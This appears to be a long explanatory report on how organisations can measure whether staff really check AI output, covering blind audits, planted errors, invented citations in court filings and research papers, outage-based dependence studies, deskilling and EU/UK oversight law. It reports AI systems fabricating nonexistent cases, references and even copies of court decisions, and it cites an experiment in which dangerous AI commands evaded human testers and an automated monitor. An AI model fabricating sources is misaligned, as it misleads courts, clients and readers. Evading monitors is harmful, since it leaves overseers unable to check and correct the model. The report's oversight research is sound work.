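In a blind audit, a second person checks the work without knowing the first reviewer's verdict. Because the audit looks for errors the AI made itself, it doesn't depend on planted errors being realistic. The Houston Forensic Science Center (2015) introduced this method in its firearms section, where a second analyst examines the same evidence.

For the claims team, a specialist could take a random 400 of the 9,800 approved drafts and decide each claim from the original documents, without seeing the AI's letter. If 16 of the letters turn out to be wrong, the escape rate among approved drafts is 4%, or about 390 letters a month, with a margin of about two percentage points either way. Adding the 100 errors that handlers caught gives a total of about 490 real errors and a catch rate of 20%, estimated without planting any errors.

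The audit's main disadvantage is the time it takes, which is 200 hours at half an hour a claim. It is also uninformative when errors are rare. If only 0.5% of approved letters were wrong, the specialist would find about two in 400, too few to tell whether handlers catch a tenth of errors or half of them. Planting 200 errors gives handlers 200 chances to catch one, however few errors the AI makes.

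*Builder, Defender, Breaker* warns that a person who sees the machine's verdict first is no longer independent of it. A specialist who reads a fluent refusal letter before opening the policy may accept the same invented exclusion that the handler did. Lijo recommends auditing finished work done without AI in the same way, because people make mistakes too. If 3% of decisions made without AI are also wrong, the AI accounts for less of the 4% than it seems to.

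### Estimating errors that nobody found

Auditors also miss things. Two of them working separately can estimate how much, using a method that biologists developed to count wild animals. Suppose two specialists check the same batch of letters. One finds 60 errors, the other finds 50, and 30 are on both lists. The second specialist found 30 of the first one's 60, which suggests a catch rate of 50%. If so, the 50 errors on the second list are half of the total:

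total errors = 60 × 50 / 30 = 100

Together the specialists found 80 different errors, so about 20 remain unseen. The first specialist's list serves as a set of planted errors for the second.

The calculation assumes that an error one specialist misses is no harder for the other to find. But specialists with the same training often miss the same errors. If the batch also had 40 paragraphs missing that neither thought to look for, the true total would be 140, but their lists would not change and the estimate would still be 100. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* traces this problem to a 1985 model of software failures, in which even teams that work separately fail on the same cases because some cases are hard for everyone. This method would have missed the seven deletions that no system found in Litvak's test, however many of those systems took part.

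Anthropic's experiment shows how far wrong the estimate can be, because the true number of dangerous commands is known to be 1,053. Treating the testers and the automated check as two reviewers gives an estimate of 143 × 937 / 137, or about 978, which is 7% too low. The error is much larger for the commands that both reviewers missed. Together they stopped 943, so the estimate implies that about 35 got past both, when 110 did. The estimate was low because the testers stopped 14.6% of the commands that the automated check blocked, but only 5.2% of those it allowed.

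The estimate can also be too high if the reviewers look for different things. If one specialist had concentrated on sums and the other on policy wording, they might have found only 10 errors in common, and the formula would have estimated 300. Pairing a person with an AI reviewer risks this because the two tend to comment on different faults in code. It is safer to give both reviewers the same instructions and calculate the total separately for each kind of error.

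### What a run of clean audits can prove

An audit that finds no errors does not show that there are none. If a share p of letters are wrong, the chance that k randomly chosen letters are all correct is (1 − p) to the power of k. That chance falls to about 5% when p is 3/k. So after k clean audits, an organization can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3/k:

| Clean audits | Error rate is below about |
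|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Lijo applied this rule to 140 AI-written financial briefs, none of which contained an error, and concluded that the error rate was below 2.1%. Under the costs in that experiment, checking was worthwhile only if the error rate was above 4.5%, and ruling out a rate that high takes about 67 audits with no errors. The insurer could use the same reasoning to decide when handlers may stop checking a simple type of letter. Finding one error in 300 audits, instead of none, raises the upper limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

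The rule applies only to the kind of work that the auditor sampled. If 15 of the 300 audited letters were large refusals, the limit for large refusals is 3/15, or 20%. The rule also holds only if the auditor finds every error. An auditor who finds 80% of them would need 375 clean audits to support the same 1% limit. The count of clean audits has to start again after a software update that could change the drafts.

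### Planting errors without causing harm

At a catch rate of 20%, handlers would approve 160 of the 200 planted errors. If those approvals took effect as usual, 160 people would receive wrong decisions because of the test. The insurer therefore needs a block, hidden from the handlers, that holds every planted letter and payment after approval. It should test the block before planting any errors, because even a 1% failure rate would let one or two letters out.

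Fictional claims are safer than altered drafts for real claims, because a real customer would have to wait while the insurer replaced the altered draft. But a fictional claim needs a convincing policy, photographs and customer record. The Houston laboratory makes mock evidence for its planted cases. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* explains that case managers stand between the people who request tests and the analysts who do them, so a planted case can arrive in the same way as any other.

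The laboratory's experience suggests that carefully planted cases can go unnoticed. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hund, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the laboratory submitted 973 planted cases between 2015 and 2018 and completed 901. Analysts recognized 51 as tests, or about 6% of those completed. Other analysts may have guessed without saying so.

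The result can be distorted if the claims handlers recognize even a few planted drafts. Suppose they recognize 20 of the 200 and reject them all. Their other 20 catches then come from 180 unrecognized drafts, so their real catch rate is about 11%, not 20%. At that rate, the 100 real errors they caught would be out of a total of 900, and the estimate of escaped errors would double from 400 to 800. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* advises keeping planted errors secret and changing them regularly. The insurer could also ask handlers to report any draft they believe is a test and leave those drafts out of the calculation.

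The test also takes up working time. If handlers spent six minutes on each of the 200 drafts, they would lose 20 hours, just under 2% of the team's month. The Houston laboratory aims for a higher rate, planting cases equal to 5% of each section's output in the previous year, according to CSAFE, a US research center for forensic statistics. At that rate, the claims team would get about 500 planted drafts a month and spend up to 50 hours on them.

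Planting errors also means deceiving staff, who may resent it and start to treat colleagues' honest mistakes as traps. The insurer can reduce the deception by announcing that it plants errors, without saying when, and explaining how it will use the results. Airports use such results to judge individual screeners, but the claims team is too small for that. Each of the eight handlers would see only about 25 planted errors a month. A handler who caught five would have a catch rate of 20%, give or take about 16 percentage points, and that margin is too wide to tell a careful handler from a careless one.

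## What do mistakes that reach the outside world reveal?

Some of an AI's own mistakes work like planted errors, because people outside the organization can find them and infer that nobody checked. Suppose a law firm files a brief citing a court case that does not exist. Anyone who looked for the case in a legal database would have found nothing, so the citation is strong evidence that nobody at the firm looked. A brief that misstates a real case is weaker evidence, because a lawyer may have read the case and misunderstood it.

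An invented citation is a good sign that nobody checked the output, because a simple lookup would expose it and people who work from real sources rarely produce one. The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a US injury claim against an airline. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, the claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When their opponents and the court challenged the citations, the lawyers submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also made up. In June 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

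The marker covers only one item, since a lawyer who never looked up one case may have checked every other line of the brief. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, found that a growing number of nonexistent papers have entries in Google Scholar because other papers cite them. An author who searched for such a title could find the entry and stop there. In research, an invented reference therefore shows that nobody opened the cited work, but not always that nobody searched for it.

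### Invented cases in court

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-invented material. It held 2,334 cases by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Charlotin finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction. With some exceptions, he includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. The database therefore misses fake citations that no judge or opponent noticed, and those that a lawyer withdrew before the court mentioned them.

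Nobody knows what share of court filings has been checked for fake citations, so the 2,334 cases cannot be turned into a rate. Their geographic distribution also depends on where Charlotin can get court information. The legal software vendor Vaquill noted that 1,492 of the 2,184 cases listed on 10 October were from the United States, where Charlotin says this information is more accessible.

The database is also a poor guide to organizations because most of its cases involve people representing themselves (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). But organizations make the same mistake. *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a Guardian report that a senior prosecutor for the Crown Prosecution Service in England cited an imaginary precedent. The Guardian understood that the precedent came from an AI response generated during an internet search.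 A record of which staff had opened a chatbot would not have included this use.

An invented citation is better evidence that nobody checked it than that an AI wrote it. On 4 December, the Nebraska Supreme Court ruled on a brief that cited two fictitious cases. The lawyer admitted not checking the brief sufficiently but said no generative AI had been used to write the section with those citations, and the court did not determine where the cases came from. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) reports that a tracker of AI incidents nevertheless listed generative AI as the system involved.

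### Invented references in research

Research papers allow better measurement than court filings, because anyone can download a conference's published papers and compare their references with databases of real work. GPTZero, which sells tools for detecting AI text and invented citations, did this for NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. Shmatko, Adam and colleagues scanned 4,841 papers for *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers* and confirmed 100 faulty citations in just over 50 papers, about 1% of those scanned. At least three reviewers had evaluated each paper. The scan covered about 92% of the 5,290 accepted papers reported in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026).

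GPTZero had a product to promote, and it used a broad definition. Some of the 100 citations name a real paper but list the wrong authors, which could be a copying error.

In *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe examined all 17,842 papers from six conferences on language technology in 2024 and 2025. Their software looked for references that mentioned those conferences or a large preprint site, and flagged any whose title had no close match in the databases. They then checked the flagged references by hand, stopping at the first invented one in each paper. They found 295 papers with at least one invented reference. The share of such papers rose from 0.28% in 2024 to 2.59% in 2025.

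The software had flagged 2,950 papers, ten times as many as the hand check confirmed. Many of the false alarms came from errors in reading the reference list. But the confirmed count of 295 is a minimum, because the software skipped references to most other publications.

Conference organizers now run similar checks themselves. ICLR (2026), another large AI conference, screened submissions with software, had at least three people review each paper with flagged references, and rejected every paper with a confirmed fake reference. It rejected 779 of 19,525 submissions for violations of all kinds, so at most 4.0% of submissions had confirmed fake references. ACL, the Association for Computational Linguistics, found nonexistent references in more than 100 papers it had already accepted for its 2026 conference, but did not say how many papers it had checked.

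Invented references are rarer in medicine but have also increased. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) summarizes Topaz and colleagues' audit of about 2.5 million biomedical papers. One paper in 2,828 had a fabricated reference in 2023, compared with one in 277 in early 2026. The audit checked only references with a standard identifier, about 77% of the total, and did not prove that AI had produced every fake.

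Zhao and colleagues estimated the rate of invented references by trying to match 111 million references to real publications. Some had always failed to match because of typing errors or obscure sources, so the researchers took the failure rate before ChatGPT as a baseline and counted only the excess. This gave them an overall rate without having to decide whether each reference was fake. If 1.0% of references failed to match before ChatGPT and 1.4% fail now, for example, the estimate is 0.4%, or 400 invented references in every 100,000. By August 2025 the actual excess was between 0.21% and 0.39% in three of the four collections they studied, and 1.91% in the fourth, SSRN, which hosts working papers in social science and law.

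The study also gives something close to a catch rate. Zhao and colleagues tracked 2,241 biology preprints with unmatched references through to journal publication. The published versions still contained 85.3% of the invented references, so authors, reviewers and editors had together removed only about 15%. Reviewers mainly judge a paper's argument, so they may be better at catching errors that affect its conclusions.

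### Two consultancy reports

In October 2025, Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee for a report to the Australian government that contained invented references. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, had noticed them when he read the published report. Deloitte disclosed in a corrected version that the team had used generative AI. In June 2026, TechRadar's Hale (2026) reported a similar problem in a publication about AI by KPMG, another large consultancy.

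These cases show that firms that sell their expertise can let unchecked output reach paying clients and the public. They don't show how often this happens. Rudge examined one report, not a random sample, and found the errors because he knew the field. Many consultancy reports go only to the client, which may have hired the consultants because it lacked that knowledge.

### Why the count can rise while checking improves

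The number of known cases depends on four quantities:

visible cases = documents using AI × AI error rate × share missed in review × share later discovered

Only the third concerns checking. It equals 1 − d, where d is the catch rate. Here are three imaginary years in one country's courts, where an error means a document with at least one invented citation:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
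| Documents using AI | 10,000 | 40,000 | 50,000 |
| AI error rate | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| Share missed in review | 40% | 20% | 60% |
| Share later discovered | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| Documents filed with an error | 400 | 400 | 300 |
| Visible cases | 100 | 200 | 150 |

In the second year, the share of errors that lawyers miss halves, but the number of visible cases doubles because more documents use AI and judges and opponents have started looking for fakes. In the third year, the share of errors that lawyers miss triples, but the number of visible cases falls because the AI rarely invents anything.

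Charlotin's database may now show a fall of this kind. It lists 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second and 376 for the third. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools, which would mean a lower AI error rate. If he is right, lawyers and litigants may be checking AI output no more than before.

Delays in adding cases to the database could also account for part of the fall. The database grew by 150 cases between 10 October and Robert's article of 23 November, but the article gives only 117 for the fourth quarter so far, so at least 33 of the new entries seem to concern decisions from earlier quarters. The third quarter would need another 86 cases to match the first, so delays may not explain the whole decline. The fourth-quarter figure is too incomplete to compare with the others.

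A running total can give the opposite impression, because it grows even when new cases are becoming rarer. The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a UK tracker of confirmed and suspected cases, which stood at 76 on 3 September in *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations* (Lee, 2026) and had reached 100 eight weeks later in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026). The higher total does not show that the problem is getting worse.

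### Complaints, reverted code and incidents

Organizations have their own records of mistakes that reached the outside world, such as customers' complaints, corrected letters, code that programmers merged and later removed, and reports of service failures. The number of these records depends on the same four quantities, and the share of mistakes later discovered is often small. A customer whose claim an insurer wrongly refused may complain, but one whom it overpaid probably will not. Even wrongly refused customers may stay silent, and Cigna seems to have expected that most of them would.

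Complaints also arrive late. Suppose each month's letters eventually lead to 30 justified complaints: 6 in the same month, 15 in the next and 9 in the month after. The insurer then receives 30 a month. If the handlers stop checking in June and the number of wrong letters doubles, complaints rise to 36 in June, 51 in July and 60 in August. A monthly count that averages 30 often varies by five or six through chance, so the June figure would not stand out. By the time the change is obvious, two more months of letters have gone out.

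When a complaint arrives, its cause may be unclear. The AI may have misread the policy, the handler may have introduced the mistake while editing, or the customer's documents may have been incomplete. Even if the AI made the mistake, the handler may have checked the letter and missed it. Few of these mistakes are natural markers, so most complaints do not show whether anyone checked the letter.

Counting reverts has similar weaknesses. Programmers may revert a sound change because the company has dropped a feature, and they often fix a faulty change with a new one instead of reverting it. The slight fall in reverts at the company that He and colleagues studied is therefore weak evidence that the decline in human review did no harm.

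Counts of incidents that involve AI-written code can also mislead when AI writes most of the code. Suppose AI wrote 800 of the 1,000 changes that the insurer's programmers merged in a quarter. If 2% of the AI's changes and 4% of the human-written ones later cause an incident, there are 16 AI incidents and 8 human ones. AI code is then involved in two-thirds of all incidents, although each AI change was half as likely to cause one.

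The insurer would learn more by tracing each incident to the change that caused it and checking what review that change received. Suppose 500 of the 800 AI changes had no human review, and 13 of the 16 AI incidents came from those. The incident rate is 2.6% for changes without human review and 1.0% for the rest. This suggests that review helps, but with only 16 incidents the difference could be due to chance. If programmers skip review mainly for low-risk changes, the comparison also understates the benefit of review.

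### From a count to a rate

Nobody properly checked a citation that is confirmed to be invented, so the count of such citations is a minimum for the number of unchecked items. The true number is higher, because an author who skips lookups also accepts references that happen to be real. If an AI invents 5% of the references it supplies and nobody looks any of them up, there are on average 19 unchecked real references for each invented one. If it invents 1%, there are 99. As AI improves, counting visible mistakes therefore detects a smaller share of unchecked work.

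Examining every document shows how often errors escaped, but not how often anyone checked. Zhao and colleagues' highest estimate for the three collections with lower rates is that 0.39% of references were fake. If AI supplied a tenth of all references and invented 20% of those, fakes would have made up 2% of all references before anyone checked, and authors must have missed about a fifth of them. If AI supplied the same share but invented only 5% of it, fakes would have made up 0.5%, and authors must have missed nearly four-fifths. Experiments from 2023 to 2025 produced rates of invention from 19.9% to 91.4%, depending on the model and the task, so even a good guess at the rate of invention leaves a wide range for the share of fakes that authors missed.

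Zhao and colleagues avoided this problem by following preprints into journals, where they could see the same references before and after review. An organization that keeps both its AI drafts and its final documents can do the same. The insurer's refusal letters cite numbered policy clauses, so software could search all 10,000 drafts, and then the letters that handlers approved, for clause numbers that do not exist in the customer's policy. If 40 drafts cite a nonexistent clause and 30 of the approved letters still do, the handlers caught a quarter of these errors, give or take about 13 percentage points.

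The insurer should run the second search after approval but before the letters go out, so it can stop the 30 faulty ones. The result would cover only nonexistent clauses, and a letter can also misread a real one. Zhao and colleagues make the same point about research, where real references that do not support the claim are more common than invented ones and harder to detect. To find errors that a simple lookup can't expose, the insurer would still need a blind audit of randomly chosen letters.

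## What happens when the AI is taken away?

The insurer can measure how much the claims team depends on its AI by taking the AI away and observing how well the team works without it. The rate at which the team checks drafts doesn't measure this, because the team could check every draft and still depend on the AI.

The measure is the drop in output, speed or quality when the AI is gone. It needs two comparisons, one with current work using the AI and one with work from before the company adopted it. Suppose the insurer's records and a short trial give these speeds:

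| | Claims per handler-hour |
|---|---|
| Before the AI | 2.5 |
| Now, with the AI | 8.9 |
| Now, without the AI | 2.0 |

Without the AI, the team handles 6.9 fewer claims an hour. The AI had added 6.4 of these, and the other 0.5 is speed that handlers have since lost, perhaps because they are out of practice or because claims have become harder. Practice might restore the 0.5 but not the 6.4. The insurer should make the same comparisons for accuracy, since handlers under pressure can keep up their speed by deciding claims carelessly.

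Old records are a poor baseline if the work has changed, so some researchers compare people who lose the AI with people who never had it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which some participants, chosen at random, had an AI assistant for 12 fraction problems and then lost it without warning for the last three. They solved 57% of those last three problems, while participants who had worked alone throughout solved 74%.

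That gap probably overstated the AI's effect. The researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people who were bad at fractions could meet that cutoff by copying the AI's answers. In a second experiment, which tested everyone before the AI appeared, the gap shrank from 17 percentage points to six (71% against 77%). Even the smaller gap may not mean that anyone lost a skill. The session lasted only about 15 minutes, and the people without AI had just practiced on 11 problems that many of the others had let the AI solve.

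### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On 1 April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and access returned in late April. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, treated the ban as a natural experiment, an outside event that splits people into groups much as a trial would. They followed more than 36,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain for four working days before and after the ban. If output changed differently in Italy than in the other countries, the ban was the likely cause.

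Overall, the ban had no significant effect on whether Italian developers produced any work on a given day. Their daily chance of closing an issue (a bug report or a request for a change) fell by 0.45 percentage points, about a third of the 1.4% average. But developers with newer accounts, whom the study treats as less experienced, became about two percentage points more likely to produce work on a given day, from an average of 23%. Projects also accepted more of their proposed changes.

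Taking a tool away can therefore help if people lose more time to its wrong answers than they save with its right ones. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest this explanation, but they also consider that ChatGPT may have been a distraction. Today's models make far fewer coding errors, so the result is a poor guide to what a ban would do now.

A second study of the ban, *Beyond Code* (2025), found that Italian users' productivity fell by 8.7% immediately afterwards. The studies disagree about whether the ban did any general harm. Both also probably understate the effect of losing ChatGPT, because some Italians got around the block with software that hides a user's location. If 30% of developers kept using ChatGPT, an average fall of 8.7% would mean the rest slowed by about 12%.

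### What outages show

Service failures are shorter than the Italian ban but much more common. ICT Business' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* reports that days of major disruption at four AI apps rose from six in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51. The count comes from users' problem reports, so it also depends on how many people use each app.

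Outages prompt dramatic claims about dependence on AI. When Claude failed for thousands of users on 24 February, a startup founder said productivity in Silicon Valley had fallen by 90%, according to NDTV's *Brief Claude AI Outage Led To "90% Productivity Drop In Silicon Valley"*. The figure may reflect how an outage feels to a developer who cannot work, but it is one person's impression, not a measurement of the region's output.

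Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, provides better evidence by matching a registry of 5,868 outages at 30 providers with records of automated trading on Ethereum, a public blockchain. Traders write programs that profit from price differences between exchanges, and the blockchain records the release of each new program and the trades it makes. Wu could therefore see whether outages affected writing programs, running them, or both.

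On the day of an eight-hour disruption at OpenAI or Anthropic, the number of accounts releasing a new trading program fell to 67% of its usual level. Over the next three days it was 82%, 66% and 123%. Programs already searching for price differences kept trading at their normal rate. These traders seem to depend on AI to build their software but not to run it.

The figures also show that postponed work can distort a measurement. The loss was a third on the first day but about 15% over all four days, probably because traders released some of the delayed programs later. The margin of error on the 15% is wide, from almost zero to 31%, and the blockchain does not record which traders use AI.

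A small drop in trading across a large group can hide a large drop among a few people. In *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding*, Xiaoxue He found that small investors' trading volume was 5.6% lower during ChatGPT outages. If ChatGPT users accounted for a tenth of that volume, they would have cut their trading by more than half. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) also studied outages in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* and concluded that a significant number of investors let ChatGPT influence their trades. But waiting an hour for ChatGPT to return shows only that an investor prefers to use it, not that they can't trade without it.

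Some people no longer need the AI. Wu cites research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues in which customer-support agents who had used an AI assistant for several months kept their faster pace when it went down, apparently because they had learned better routines from it. If the claims handlers had done the same, their speed without the AI would be above the old 2.5 claims an hour, not below it.

### Waiting, switching and relearning

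The length of a withdrawal affects what it measures. Anthropic's *Claude.ai unavailable and elevated errors on the API* (2026) records a 78-minute outage on 28 April. In that time a handler could return phone calls and leave the drafts for later, and the month's totals would show no loss. Wu's registry contains 709 disruptions that affected developers and lasted between one and 24 hours, with an average of 3.6 hours.

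When AI is unavailable for several days, people can't postpone all the work they would have used it for. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten frequent users in South Korea, six of them students, to go without AI for four working days and keep a diary. Participants put off some tasks and abandoned others. They often underestimated how long work would take, and one adjusted schedules or worked overtime to compensate. Another stopped polishing emails to a professor. Counting finished tasks would not capture the overtime or the rougher emails.

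One participant would not have joined if a coding assignment had been due that week, because they had never done one without ChatGPT. METR's difficulty recruiting developers to work without AI suggests the problem is general. Paying people only partly solves it. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) recruited 625 ChatGPT users, most of whom used it mainly for productivity, and randomly assigned them to give up AI for one day or two weeks. The study shows that a large randomized withdrawal is possible, although it examined social life rather than work. But it accepted only people willing to stop for $40 a week, which probably excluded many whose jobs depend on AI.

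If the AI is withdrawn for weeks, staff have time to relearn old methods, find another tool or get help from colleagues, so the later weeks measure how well the organization adapts rather than how much it relied on the AI. Daily results are therefore more useful than one average. If the claims team decided 112 claims on the first day without AI and 140 on the tenth, it would be back to its pre-AI speed but still far below the 500 or so a day it decides with AI.

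### Do people lose the skill?

Outages rarely last long enough to show whether people do worse because they have lost skill or because the outage surprised them. Medicine offers a better test, because doctors can do the same procedure with and without AI. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the video as the doctor watches.

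*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on four Polish centers that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021 and then used it for only some procedures. The researchers compared procedures done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients.

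The drop is too large to attribute to chance, but the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that a seasonal pattern, a longer trend or a change in the patients could also have caused the drop. Detection rates can differ greatly between types of patient. In a later Norwegian study, doctors found polyps in about 55% of patients under surveillance for earlier polyps or cancer and 28% of those who came because of symptoms. The Polish drop remained after statistical adjustment, which makes a change in patients a less likely explanation, but adjustment can account only for recorded differences. Fortune (2025) reports that Romańczyk found the result surprising and suspects that overreliance on AI is part of the cause.

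The Norwegian study did not find the same loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. They counted how often the doctors found a polyp of at least five millimeters:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
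|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was taken away than before it was introduced. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error allows for a small loss of skill, but not one as large as the Polish estimate. But the AI had not helped these doctors find more polyps, so they may never have relied on it much. The less experienced doctors were still learning throughout the study, which could have hidden a loss. Three of them also did only 14 to 25 colonoscopies in the last phase.

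Another difference between the studies is that the Polish doctors were still using AI in other procedures, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using AI. If they are right, the Polish result is the better guide to how a team will perform at the start of an outage, and the Norwegian result is the better guide to how it will perform after working without AI for some time.

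Other research is more encouraging. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' unaided detection did not decline after AI arrived, though growing experience could again have masked a loss. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who trained with AI did better in their later colonoscopies than those who trained without it, but it covered only six doctors. The Polish result is a good reason for an organization to test its staff's unaided skill, but it is too uncertain to predict what the test would find.

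### One supplier or all AI

Losing one AI product is different from losing AI altogether. Suppose the claims team can complete 10,000 claims a month with its usual system, 8,500 with a rival's and 2,240 with none. The team depends on its supplier for 1,500 claims a month and on AI of any kind for 7,760. If handlers could switch to the rival during a trial, the insurer would measure only the smaller figure.

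Many natural experiments take away one AI tool but leave others available. During Italy's ban on ChatGPT, developers could still use GitHub Copilot, Claude and Google's Bard, so the fall in productivity that *Beyond Code* found is weak evidence of how they would have managed with no AI at all. Hidden use causes the same problem inside a company. If the insurer switches off its system and handlers turn to chatbots on their phones, the team will seem less dependent on AI than it is.

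A second supplier is a useful backup only if it keeps working when the first one fails. In Wu's registry, 27% of the disruptions that an AI company explained began with a cloud service it relied on, and two AI companies may use the same one. The true share could be quite different, since 95% of the companies' status reports gave no cause. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* points out that different companies train their models on much of the same public data, so switching suppliers may not remove the AI's mistakes either.

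### Planned drills

An organization can also switch off the AI on purpose. The claims team receives about 500 claims each working day. At half an hour a claim, eight handlers working seven hours each would decide 112 claims on a day without AI and leave a backlog of about 388.

The insurer should record how long handlers take to complete their first claim without the AI. If they need three hours because nobody can find the old decision guide, the company can fix that cheaply. It should also record how long the team takes to clear the backlog once the AI returns. At six minutes for a full check, the team can handle 560 drafts a day, which is 60 more than arrive. Clearing a backlog of 388 should therefore take six or seven days. If the backlog is gone by the next evening, handlers have probably approved many drafts without checking them.

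A blind audit of the day's decisions would measure unaided accuracy, but one day has too few claims for a precise estimate. Even if the specialist redid all 112 claims and found 95% of the original decisions right, the margin of error would be about four percentage points either way.

Regular unaided work gives a better estimate with less disruption. If each handler decided ten randomly chosen claims a month without AI, the team would spend 40 hours a month on them, less than 4% of its time. After a year it would have 960 such decisions, and a specialist could estimate their accuracy to within about two percentage points by repeating 400 of them. The claims have to be chosen at random because managers may otherwise be tempted to pick easy ones.

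The work would also keep handlers in practice. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends unaided practice for people who review AI output, and cites a warning from four decades ago that more reliable automation leaves people less prepared for the rare times they must take over. But ten claims a month would not show how the team would cope if it suddenly lost the AI, so the insurer would still need an occasional full drill. It should keep the date secret, because handlers who know it may clear the hardest claims the day before.

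Some organizations cannot run such a drill safely. A hospital whose AI finds cancers that doctors miss would put patients at risk by switching it off. It would do better to test its doctors on old images. The insurer could exempt urgent claims from the drill, as long as it reports that the results exclude them.

Companies that run drills have little reason to publish the results. A bad result would alarm customers and strengthen the AI supplier's position when the contract comes up for renewal, while a good one might lead shareholders to ask why the company pays for the AI. Running a drill also means losing a day of output, and managers who expect a bad result can avoid it by skipping the drill.

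## What should an organization record, and what happens when the numbers become targets?

Blind audits, planted errors and drills take time and can embarrass the organization that runs them, so many organizations will use them only if a law requires it. The main European and British rules on human review of AI describe what a reviewer should be able to do, but leave each organization to work out whether its reviewers do it.

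### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets special rules for "high-risk" AI systems, which include many used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. The category leaves out many decisions about people, so the claims team's AI might not count as high-risk, but software that ranked the insurer's job applicants probably would.

*Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, requires suppliers to build each high-risk AI system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it. Those people must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a system's output. *Article 26*, also published by the Commission, requires organizations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to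 monitor how the systems operate.

Neither article requires anyone to measure an override rate, a review time or any other indicator of checking. They do require organizations to keep the logs that the system generates for at least six months. When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, at least two competent people must also separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. The record of those confirmations might not show whether either person compared the photographs.

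These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amendment that took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The National Law Review reports that the new date for the listed uses is 2 December 2027. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, as Bauer (2026) notes in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*.

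Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, argues that a regulator cannot verify whether a reviewer is really able to override an AI. It can see only that the company appointed and trained someone, which Bauer calls "a poor proxy". Bauer cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on scans, and automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI help. But the experiment also weakens Bauer's argument, because the researchers were able to observe the failure by having clinicians work both with and without the AI. A regulator could ask companies to run a similar test or to report what share of planted errors their reviewers catch.

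### Meaningful involvement under UK law

In the UK, a customer's rights can depend on whether a person really took part in a decision. *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, from the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, explains that special rules apply when a decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on someone and there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. Parliament put that definition into law in *Part 5 Data protection and privacy* of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. An organization that makes such decisions must provide safeguards, and the people affected have a right to challenge the result.

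If refusing a claim counts as a significant decision, any refusals among the insurer's 2,500 unopened drafts could legally be automated decisions, even though each has a handler's name beside it. If so, those customers would have rights under these rules that customers would not have if a handler had properly checked their letters. The insurer cannot tell the two groups apart from its approval log.

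The ICO has been explaining what "meaningful" involves since at least 2019, when its staff members Binns and Gallo wrote *Automated Decision Making*, about how organizations could avoid automating decisions by mistake. According to a summary on the legal news site Mondaq, the main points of the regulators' guidance at the time were that reviewers must actively check the AI's recommendation, consider all the available data, and weigh up and interpret the recommendation. An article on the legal directory Chambers adds that reviewers need the authority to change the outcome before it takes effect. These points describe good practice, but they set no minimum override rate or review time and do not include measuring either one.

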